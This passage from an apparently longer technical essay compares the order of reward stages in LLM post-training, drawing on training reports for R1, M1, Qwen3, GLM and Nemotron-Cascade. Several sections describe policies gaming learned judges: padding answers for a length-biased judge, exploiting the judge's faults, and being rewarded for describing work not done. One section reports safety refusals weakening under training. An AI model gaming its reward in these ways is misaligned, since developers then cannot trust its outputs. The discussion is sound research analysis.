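| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

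The first reinforcement learning stage raised maths accuracy by 15 points but had mixed effects on the two chat tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Most of the improvement on those tests came in the final stage, which also raised the Codeforces rating. The last column covers all 1,700 steps, so it doesn't show the effect of the judged phase separately. The Codeforces rating may have peaked at step 1,300 and then fallen, or it may have kept rising to the end.

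The Arena-Hard gain needs particular caution because an earlier DeepSeek model labelled the helpfulness model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the policy trained on something close to the test's judge. Users' votes on Chatbot Arena are better evidence that R1 had become a good assistant. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there with models from OpenAI and Google, after correction for style.

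R1's last 400 steps mixed checked problems with judged ones, so the policy still lost reward for wrong answers to the checked problems. This probably did more to protect its skills than the KL penalty did. The penalty was small, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps in the first stage and seem to have done the same in the second. R1's results therefore support a short, late phase of mixed rewards. DeepSeek reported no run that used the reward models first.

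### Controlling the judge's faults

MiniMax began reinforcement learning for M1 with only verifiable tasks, then gradually mixed in general ones. The verifiable set was much larger, with about 50,000 maths problems, 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand software engineering tasks, compared with 25,000 general prompts. MiniMax kept correcting the judge while the policy trained on its scores.

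MiniMax trained a language model, which it calls a generative reward model, to grade responses to the general prompts. Some of these prompts, such as science questions, have a known answer that can take many valid forms. For these, the reward model graded the response against the known answer on a five-level scale. For open-ended prompts, it compared the response with a reference response and gave 1 if the policy's was better, 0 if they were similar and −1 if it was worse. The reference had won a tournament among responses from several models.

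With this three-level score, making a response longer or more elaborate earns nothing extra once it beats the reference. However, a group in which every response beats the reference provides no learning signal, and a biased judge can still rate a padded response above a concise one.

The developers compared the judge's verdicts with human ones and tested how well it picked the best of several responses. For example, if at least one of eight responses is right on 80% of questions but the judge's choice is right on only 70%, the judge has missed an available right answer on 10% of questions. The judge still preferred longer responses to concise ones that may have been better. The developers tried to prevent this bias with more varied training data, examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses, and changes to its architecture, but these measures often failed once the policy began training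 against the judge.

MiniMax therefore monitored the bias during training. If the policy's responses grew longer without solving more tasks or showing deeper reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also clipped and normalized the rewards to limit the influence of extreme scores.

Length alone would have been a poor warning sign, because MiniMax wanted M1 to reason at length. Developers can tell whether longer reasoning helped on a maths problem by checking the answer, but on a creative-writing prompt they need a person or another judge to assess it. The monitoring was therefore probably least dependable where the policy relied most on the judge. *MiniMax-M1* does not give figures for how often the developers recalibrated the judge or how much recalibration helped. The method would work with either order of stages, although starting with verifiable tasks shortens the period when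 developers must monitor the judge.

MiniMax and the GLM team also combined rules with judges within individual prompts. For requests with constraints, MiniMax used a program to check the constraint and a judge to assess the response's quality. The judge thus covers what Yoon and colleagues found missing from constraint checkers. For GLM-4.5, the GLM team combined rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques, and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps of training on instruction following alone. But their published curve shows only how well the policy followed instructions, so it might not reveal a decline in answer quality.

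*GLM-5* (2026) describes the next major model in the series, which was trained with a combination of rules and two kinds of judge. It describes reward models that score outcomes directly as more consistent but easier to exploit than judges that write out an evaluation. In terms of the theory, the reward models have more systematic error and the judges that write evaluations have more random error, so those judges should be safer for a long stage. The policy also learned from expert human responses, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

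M1's training moved from checked tasks to a mixture, then partly back to checked tasks. To extend the model's maximum response from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, MiniMax removed problems that the policy already solved easily and shifted the mix towards hard maths and coding. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 83.3% to 86.0%, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 62.3% to 65.0%. The score on MultiChallenge, a test of general conversation, stayed at 44.7%. MiniMax switched to mixed training for its next model, M2.

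### Losses on maths and code in Qwen3

Qwen3 shows more clearly how a general stage affects skills trained on problems with checkable answers. After an initial round of fine-tuning, the Qwen team trained with GRPO on 3,995 such problems. The largest model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps. The team then fine-tuned the model to answer either with or without long reasoning, and finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks. The rewards for these tasks came from rules, a language model that compared responses with reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

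The team published scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. The table shows the model's scores when it reasoned before answering.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After fine-tuning | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
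| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Tool use (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

Maths scores fell by 2.4 points over the two later stages, but 1.9 of those points were lost during fine-tuning, before the policy trained on any judged reward. The remaining 0.5 points equal about a seventh of one question on a 30-question test. The drop in code scores is somewhat better evidence of harm from general reinforcement learning, since 1.5 of the 2.7 points were lost in that stage. Instruction following and tool use improved by much more than maths and code declined.

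When the model answered without long reasoning, the general stage raised its AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and its LiveCodeBench score from 31.1 to 31.3. The losses therefore seem confined to the mode that the earlier stages had specialized for hard problems. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened this specialization, and accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

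This supports the premise that skills trained with verifiable rewards mostly survive a later general stage. It is weaker evidence about judged rewards in particular, because a reward model was only one of three reward sources in that stage, and some rewards came from rules. The team kept the same division in a later model that also handles images and video. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a final phase of reasoning RL and general RL, after fine-tuning and distillation from a stronger model.

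### Recovering earlier skills through distillation

Distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, can also address forgetting by restoring lost skills at the end of training. The GLM-4.5 developers instead used it to avoid running all their reinforcement learning in one sequence. They trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, then fine-tuned a base model on millions of the experts' responses. Training the chat expert could not damage the reasoning expert because they were separate models.

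General reinforcement learning still came last, partly to repair faults that remained in the combined model, such as repetition, mixed languages and broken formatting. Each fault often appeared in fewer than 1% of responses. At a rate of 1%, a group of eight responses would include the fault only about 8% of the time, so ordinary training would seldom penalize it. The developers collected prompts that were likely to trigger these faults and trained on them separately. Developers can only repair faults they have found, which is a reason to finish with a broad stage, whether its rewards come from programs or judges.

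The same developers had also seen an early stage cause lasting harm. On their smaller experimental model, they compared training at the full 64,000-token limit from the start with raising the limit in stages. The shorter limits made the policy lose its ability to reason at length, and the final stage at the full limit did not restore it. This happened without a judge, so early damage can last even when every reward is verifiable. MiniMax also raised M1's limit in stages, but it started from the 40,000 tokens the policy already used.

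GLM-5's developers returned to training a single model in sequence, with reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then on general quality and style. Judge models gave some of the pass-or-fail rewards in the first stage, so it was not purely verified. The developers warn that optimizing for one goal after another can gradually degrade earlier skills, and they added a final distillation stage to recover them.

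In this stage, the final checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts like those it trained on. The student writes a response, and the advantage for each token is

log(teacher's probability for the token / student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student gives it 0.4, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes it less likely. Unlike ordinary GRPO, this method shows which parts of a response to change, and it needs only one response per prompt.

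Distillation restores a teacher's faults along with its skills. If a teacher from the judged stage pads its responses, the student will learn to pad on chat prompts, because it gets no reward for doing better than the teacher. Distillation can protect maths and code skills from a later judged stage, but it cannot remove habits the policy learned by exploiting the judge. *GLM-5* describes the method as effective against forgetting, but its account of the distillation stage gives no before-and-after scores.

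The Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with distillation from a larger model, though for learning new skills rather than recovering old ones. Both methods used maths and code problems and started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. Distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. If recovering a skill takes similarly little compute, some forgetting between stages may be acceptable, and their order matters less.

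Other developers have also adopted distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek-V4, distillation from several teachers replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage that had combined several expert models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses distillation within a longer sequence of stages. The survey calls the kind of teacher used for GLM-5 "a memory of a previous training stage".

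### Training without a reward model

A developer can also avoid most of the problem by leaving out the reward model. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a coding assistant from the software company JetBrains. The model has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. They chose prompts whose answers a program could check, to avoid needing a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Their grading software does include an LLM judge for free-form answers, but they never trained a model on preferences.

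*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, raises a similar concern but keeps the reward model. It treats the reward-model stage differently from reasoning and coding because a higher score doesn't always mean a better response, and it adds a length penalty. It tracks progress on prompts from outside the training set but scores the responses with the same reward model, so this check can't show whether the policy is exploiting that model's faults.

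Kojic and colleagues trained Mellum 2 on six kinds of task at once: code, maths, tool use, instructions, logic-style reasoning and factual knowledge. They followed the proposal to stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation. They trained two versions of the model this way, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

The direct version needed a separate fix for style because it had begun to reason at length in its answers, with frequent interruptions such as "wait" and "hmm". A program counted these words and reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of them. Near the end of training, maths responses averaged 0.6 such words with the penalty and 7.3 without it. A simple rule can therefore control some aspects of style without a judge, if the unwanted habit has obvious markers.

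The table shows percentages before and after reinforcement learning. The in-house comparison is a win rate against an older Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Test | Direct, before | Direct, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 29.9 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 58.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.9 | 37.2 | 75.1 | 69.9 |
| Tool use over several turns | 43.1 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 |
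| IFEval | 69.3 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| In-house comparison | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| Harmful responses on HarmBench | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

Both versions did slightly better in the in-house comparison, so training on checked tasks did not make them worse assistants by that measure. But the reasoning version lost 5.2 points on LiveCodeBench, even though code made up more than a fifth of its training prompts. This loss is about twice Qwen3's combined loss over fine-tuning and general reinforcement learning. A fall of this size in a checked skill therefore does not by itself show that a reward model caused it.

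The more serious problem is the rise in harmful responses, which nearly tripled in rate for the direct version. Kojic and colleagues compare this to the way preference training can weaken a model's refusals, but the recipe included no preference training. A more likely cause is that none of the six kinds of task covered safety. Throughout reinforcement learning, the policy earned rewards for completing requests and few or none for refusing them. It had learned to refuse during the earlier fine-tuning, and training on tasks with verifiable rewards appears to have weakened that behavior. Including safety prompts with a judged reward in the mix might have prevented this, and adding them in a later stage might have repaired it.

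## Training reports that put judged rewards first or mix the two

NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-Cascade models on a reward model's scores before training them on any task with checkable answers, the reverse of the order DeepSeek used for R1 and MiniMax used for M1. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives scores after every stage and describes two other orders that the team tried and dropped. Few other training reports include as much detail about order.

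### RLHF before maths and code

The developers fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, then ran five reinforcement learning stages: RLHF, instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. They put RLHF first because it made responses less verbose and repetitive, so the models could solve more problems within a fixed token limit. They also wanted general training to come before specialized training so that it would not overwrite the specialized skills.

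The table follows the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering.

| Test | After fine-tuning | RLHF | Instructions | Maths | Code | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

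The RLHF stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, although its prompts included no maths or competitive programming. The stage that trained on programming problems raised it by 2.9 points. LiveCodeBench grades answers with test cases, so a judge's preferences cannot explain the 10.6-point gain.

Some of the improvement may come from finishing more responses. The developers found that small and medium-sized fine-tuned models left 15 to 20% of their AIME responses incomplete at a limit of 32,000 tokens. A model that finishes 80% of its responses and gets 85% of those right scores 68%. If it learns to finish 95% and still gets 85% of those right, its score rises to 81% with no improvement in reasoning. The real gain from finishing would be smaller, because the unfinished problems tend to be harder and the developers tested with a higher limit of 64,000 tokens.

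It is also unclear how much of the shortening came from the judge's preferences. The RLHF stage limited responses to 12,000 tokens, and those cut off at that limit usually got low scores because the reward model had not been trained to score unfinished text. The later maths stage, which used a checker as its reward, also shortened responses. It began with a limit of 24,000 tokens, and the share of unfinished responses to training problems fell from 30–50% to about 15% in roughly 100 steps. A short stage with a checker and a tight limit might therefore have brought some of the same benefit.

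Either way, the judged stage made responses shorter with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and a tight limit. This goes against one argument for leaving the judge until last, which is that length bias would make responses too long for the next stage.

The RLHF stage also lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the RLHF prompts and the test's prompts, and to a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage trained the model on those constraints with a checker and raised the score by 37.8 points. A verified stage can therefore reverse a loss from an earlier judged stage, at least when the checker measures the skill that declined.

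NVIDIA's model also kept most of its gain from the judge. RLHF had raised its Arena-Hard score by 18.2 points. The score fell by 3.6 points during instruction-following training and ended at 85.8, still 14.1 points above where it was before RLHF. Cai and colleagues' Llama model, by contrast, lost its chat ability when it was trained on maths after chat. One likely reason is that the Llama model started from a base model, whereas NVIDIA's had already learned to hold a conversation during fine-tuning.

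### Which prompts the reward model scored

The developers kept maths and competitive programming out of RLHF because, on those subjects, they trusted the reward model less than a checker. In an early experiment that included maths prompts, accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell by 2%. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so the developers drew the RLHF prompts from that data.

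Nemotron-Cascade therefore follows the reliability argument in giving each prompt the most reliable reward available, but not in ordering the stages. A developer can accept that checkers are better than judges for maths and still have good reasons to run the judged stage before the maths stage.

### The orders NVIDIA dropped

In an early version, maths and code came first, followed by RLHF and instruction following. The developers changed the order after finding that a model that had already been through RLHF started the maths stage with stronger reasoning and needed far fewer steps.

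This argument is about how much training the maths stage needs, and the final result might have been similar from a different starting point. The developers tried their maths recipe on five 8-billion-parameter checkpoints, and all reached about 90% on the 2024 AIME within 500 steps. It is unclear how many of the five had been through RLHF, but the figures suggest that the starting point affects how long the stage takes more than it affects the final score. Running the maths stage directly after RLHF, with no instruction-following stage in between, also gave very similar results.

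In another trial, the developers swapped the order of the RLHF and instruction-following stages and reported "much worse results" without giving figures. Both stages train largely on everyday requests, so their subject matter differs less than that of maths and chat. The trial therefore tests reward order more directly than most, although the two rewards still measure different things.

The scores suggest that the swapped order failed because RLHF damaged a skill the model had just learned. RLHF lowered the IFEval score by about 21 points, and in the swapped order no instruction-following stage would have come afterwards to repair the loss. If this explanation is right, a stage with verifiable rewards that damaged the skill as badly would have caused the same problem.

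### A judge that counts only when the check passes

In the instruction-following stage, scores on Arena-Hard fell when a constraint checker was the only reward. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for a summary within 300 words, where a badly written summary earns full reward if it is short enough. Yoon and colleagues measured this gap in constraint checkers.

For the models that always reason, the developers added the reward model from the RLHF stage:

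reward = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the response passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Here z is the reward model's score, normalized within the group as in GRPO, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the example below, response C is the best written but breaks the constraint.

| Response | Passes check | Reward model's score | z | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
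| A | Yes | 3 | +0.45 | 1.61 | +0.89 |
| B | Yes | 1 | −0.45 | 1.39 | +0.54 |
| C | No | 5 | +1.34 | 0 | −1.69 |
| D | Yes | −1 | −1.34 | 1.21 | +0.25 |

Every passing response gets a reward above 1, so the judge only ranks the passing responses and cannot put a failing one above them. Response D is poorly written but still has a positive advantage because C's failure lowers the mean reward.

If C had also passed, only the judge's scores would separate the four responses. Their rewards would lie between 1.21 and 1.79, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +1.32 for C and −1.32 for D. As the policy gets better at meeting constraints, every response passes in more of the groups, and the judge provides more of the learning signal unless the developers filter those groups out. This combined reward therefore gives the judge the most influence late in the stage,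 when the policy has had the most time to learn the judge's faults.

NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning. The developers ran the instruction-following stage only on answers without reasoning, because they think the model is less likely to exploit the checker when it answers directly. The model's IFEval score rose by 40.3 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 2.1. The improvement in instruction following carried over to answers with reasoning, where the model scored 85.3 on IFEval.

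### Instruction following first in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Three months later, the same group reversed the order of these two stages in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. The table compares the two sequences.

| Stage | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RLHF (reward model) | Instruction following (checker) |
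| 2 | Instruction following (checker, with the reward model in some versions) | Multiple choice, tool use and structured output (checkers) |
| 3 | Maths (checker) | Distillation (earlier checkpoints as teachers) |
| 4 | Code (tests) | RLHF (LLM judge) |
| 5 | Software engineering (mostly an LLM judge) | Long documents (LLM judge) |
| 6 | – | Code (tests) |
| 7 | – | Software engineering (LLM judge and tests) |

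Neither model follows a purely verified-first or judged-first order. The last stage of the first Nemotron-Cascade counts as mostly judge-based because the developers did not run the repaired code. If a patch differed from the human-written one, they asked a language model whether the two did the same thing and used its probability of "yes" as the reward. Unusable patches received −1 and unchanged code received 0.

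In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, training with this judge raised the share of issues resolved from 38.8% to 42.3%, while training with a program that compared the text of the patches raised it to 41.2%. For specialized work of this kind, a judge with a reference may be a better reward than the simplest automatic check.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for starting Nemotron-Cascade 2 with instruction following. First, this stage can lower scores on tests such as Arena-Hard, and their new version of RLHF can restore them afterwards with almost no effect on instruction following. Second, the stage produces a strong checkpoint that can serve as a teacher in the distillation stage.

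They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves and learns. They changed the order because better fine-tuning data and more varied training tasks had changed their model's behavior. Their rule of thumb is to order the stages so that they harm one another as little as possible while getting the most out of the highest-priority skills. By this rule, RLHF had to come before instruction-following training for the first model because it damaged that skill. It did not do so in the second model, so it could come afterward.

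The IFBench scores support this. The model scored 83.1% after the instruction-following stage and 82.9% at the end of training, so the later stages lowered its score by only 0.2 percentage points.

Several changes could explain why RLHF became less harmful. The first model's RLHF ran for about 800 steps, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each prompt, or roughly 820,000 responses in total. The second model's ran for about 30 steps with 16 responses to each prompt, or roughly 61,000 in total. The second run also added a KL penalty and used a stronger judge, a 235-billion-parameter model that reasons about two responses before scoring them. The judge compared every pair of responses to the same prompt, making 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per step. A bonus for concise, good-quality responses limited their length.

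The developers don't separate the effects of these changes. But a judged stage 13 times smaller than its predecessor, placed after a verified one, is close to what the verified-first argument recommends. They also found that running RLHF on both direct answers and answers with reasoning reduced instruction following too much for the model to recover fully, so they used only answers with reasoning. The first model had trained on both kinds of answer.

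### Distillation in the middle of the sequence

Careful ordering did not prevent all the damage. Yang and colleagues found that some stages with verifiable rewards lowered the model's entropy and shortened its reasoning, which hurt its performance in maths. They recovered the lost performance with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token of a response that the student wrote. GLM-5's developers used the same method at the end of training.

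The stage used three teachers, all from the same fine-tuned model. The teacher for maths was that model before any reinforcement learning. The teacher for general chat was a copy trained separately with RLHF, and the teacher for the skills covered in the earlier verified stages was a checkpoint from those stages. Because the teachers and the student share a vocabulary, the method can compare their probabilities token by token.

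In a test on maths prompts alone, distillation raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, matching the teacher's score. GRPO reached 91.0% after 25 steps. The maths teacher had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the model must have scored about 92% before the first stage. The finished model scored 92.4%, so the full sequence of reinforcement learning seems to have mostly preserved accuracy on this test rather than raising it.

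Distillation was also an efficient way to teach models what a judge rewards. The table shows scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard-V2 for models that started from the same checkpoint.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Between steps 100 and 160 of RLHF, the creative-writing score rose while the score on hard prompts fell by a point. The drop is too small to show over-optimization, but it gives little reason to train for longer.

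The chat teacher learned from judged rewards in a separate branch of training, and the main model learned from that teacher before its own RLHF stage began. Judged rewards therefore shaped Nemotron-Cascade 2 earlier than the list of stages suggests, and the 30 steps of RLHF were only part of its judged training.

### Preference pairs before verifiable rewards

Putting preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR is much more common than NVIDIA's first order. Tulu 3, which named RLVR, trained with DPO on preference pairs and then with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3, a later open model, followed the same sequence.

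On the surface, this is judged training first. But DPO doesn't give the policy a reward for new responses. It takes a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, and trains the policy so that this probability rises:

sigmoid(β × [log(π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂))])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 20 times as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected response half as likely. The bracket is then log 40, or 3.7, and the probability is 59%. The calculation uses only the two responses in the data.

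In DPO, a person or a judge chose between the paired responses before training began, so the policy can't be rewarded for producing something new that the judge overrates. In reinforcement learning against a live judge, that can happen at every step. DPO can still teach a bias that is present across the pairs, but Zhang and colleagues found that it amplified formatting biases less than repeated scoring of fresh responses did. The success of Tulu 3's sequence is therefore good evidence that preference tuning can come early, but weak evidence about using a live judge at that stage.

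In *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to questions about his course, Lambert recalls from Tulu 3 that models trained with RLVR were very good at changing selected behaviours. They could learn maths, for instance, without getting worse at unrelated tasks. If RLVR is this selective, running it after preference tuning should undo little of what that tuning taught. But Mellum 2's refusals weakened during training on checkable tasks, which suggests that this selectivity can't be relied on for safety.

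In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that nearly every strong reasoning or agent model is trained with fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model learns from every token, and training rarely breaks. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a whole response before it learns anything, and training often collapses. Verma therefore recommends teaching as much as possible with the more efficient and stable methods, and saving reinforcement learning for what only it can teach.

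This argument favours starting with offline preference tuning over reinforcement learning, whether the rewards come from a checker or a judge. It gives no reason to put either of those two first. Verma's examples, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, fit the claim only in part, because both were trained with reward models only after a stage with verifiable rewards.

Verma often skips preference tuning for tasks with checkable answers, because a program can check them and a learned judge "is exactly the thing that gets gamed". A web agent that had to interact with users as well as complete its tasks correctly went through all three steps. Its preference pairs could come from automated safety checks or production results, so preference tuning does not have to depend on anyone's taste.

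### Training on every kind of task at once

After M1, MiniMax mixed verifiable and general tasks from the start. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) argues that training only on agent tasks risks losing general reasoning and knowledge, and that training on one domain after another erodes gains from earlier domains. MiniMax therefore included reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general requests in every stage of M2's reinforcement learning.

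The stages still differed, with more reasoning and general requests early on and more coding and agent tasks, harder problems and longer responses later. General requests need a judge most often, so M2's judged training was probably heaviest near the start, the opposite of M1. MiniMax credits mixing with improving reasoning, specialized skills and everyday use at the same time, but doesn't compare it with training in separate stages.

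DeepSeek made a similar change after R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) merges reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into a single reinforcement learning stage, to avoid the forgetting that separate stages can cause. DeepSeek saw steady improvement as it increased the reinforcement learning budget, which exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, so a stage that undid an earlier one would have wasted a lot of money. V4 later replaced the mixed stage with distillation.

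The Korean company SK Telecom mixed rewards for a different reason, which is closer to the concerns about judges. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model with 688 billion parameters, training on one capability at a time often led the policy to exploit that capability's reward and get worse at whatever the stage left out. Every stage therefore combined instruction following, human preference and tool use, and later stages added safety. Programs checked constraints and individual tool calls, and LLM judges scored most of the rest.

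Mixing the two kinds of reward can limit exploitation of the judge only if behaviour learned on one kind of prompt carries over to the other. Suppose the policy learns to pad its answers to open-ended questions because the judge scores long ones higher. Other prompts in the same batch may set a word limit, but that limit penalises padding only in responses to those prompts. The penalty will reduce padding everywhere if padding is a general habit, but a policy that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can keep to the limit where there is one and still pad its answers to open-ended questions.

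Besides mixing the two kinds of reward, SK Telecom used a program to check responses on long agent tasks before the judge scored them. Any response that was not a valid series of tool calls got the lowest reward and never went to the judge, so the policy could not be rewarded for fluently describing work it had not done. NVIDIA's combined reward has the same structure. MiniMax filtered training examples for app development in a similar way, first rejecting any app that failed to run and then assessing how the rest worked and looked. All three companies put the check before the judge within a single response, whatever the order of their training stages.

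The SK Telecom recipe provides little evidence about whether judged training preserves maths ability, because the developers left maths and coding out of reinforcement learning, which they thought better suited to the other capabilities. They still used stages in a looser sense. At each stage boundary, they looked for the model's weakest behaviours, wrote new data to address them and changed the proportions of the mixture.

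Mixing has practical drawbacks, which were a large part of NVIDIA's case against it. A program can check a maths answer almost at once, but checking one batch of code for the first Nemotron-Cascade took about seven minutes, even after its developers had sped it up. In a mixed batch, the maths problems have to wait for the code. The best settings also differ between stages. RLHF used a sampling temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 12,000 tokens, while the code stage used a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of at least 44,000.

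Mixed tasks can still end up being trained in sequence if some take much longer than others. MiniMax reports that some agent tasks finish in seconds and others take hours. If the trainer takes whichever responses finish first, the early updates come mostly from short, easy tasks and the later ones from long, hard tasks. To prevent this, MiniMax let the trainer take finished responses in any order, but only from a window covering about the first 30% of the queue. The window moves forward only after the trainer has used the oldest tasks in it.

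A mixture can also give judged rewards more weight than intended, because checked groups drop out more often than judged ones, as they did in the Indian-language run. If a batch has 64 prompts of each kind and loses 42% of the checked groups, 37 remain, and judged groups provide 63% of the learning signal instead of half. A developer who wants an even mixture has to sample extra checked prompts or remove those the policy already solves every time.

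NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on multiple-choice questions, tool use and structured output in one stage, because combining them didn't lower any test scores and their responses take similar amounts of time to generate and check. Long-document training has its own stage, because adding other tasks to it made the model worse on unrelated tests.

The developers disagree about how much training in separate stages harms earlier skills. MiniMax treats such harm as normal, while Wang and colleagues say it is rare. They argue that in reinforcement learning a policy keeps sampling its old behaviours and retains those that still earn reward, and they expect harm mainly when two stages reward opposite behaviours on similar prompts. Their results fit this, since the one large loss was in instruction following, where the reward model and the checker rewarded different behaviours.

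Recent research gives some support to each side. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained a policy on a sequence of tasks with verifiable rewards and found only modest forgetting. It attributes this to reasoning that the tasks share, citing as evidence that their updates pointed in similar directions on average and that performance on one puzzle improved both before its own stage and during later ones. *ACLArena* (2026) studied agents trained in stages on more varied tasks and found that the updates were only partly aligned and that transfer and forgetting were uneven. Maths and code may therefore be safe to train in sequence, while a stage on a very different kind of task needs more care.

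*Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano as an example of mixed training. NVIDIA also used the same pretrained model for Nemotron-Cascade 2, which it trained in stages. The staged model scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6 against 68.3% for the mixed one, and 82.9% on IFBench against 71.5%. But the staged model also had newer and much larger fine-tuning datasets. Before reinforcement learning, it already scored about 92% on the 2025 AIME, above the mixed model's final 89.1%, so the gap between the two models is better evidence of the effect of fine-tuning than of staging.

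Lambert calls Nemotron-Cascade "a fun paper" but says the field has not accepted its sequential recipe as state of the art. He says companies use a surprising number of training stages and often split a model into branches and merge them again. He sees an approach emerging in which developers train specialists in parallel and combine them into one student by on-policy distillation, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers still have to decide how much each specialist should influence the student and what to train after combining them.
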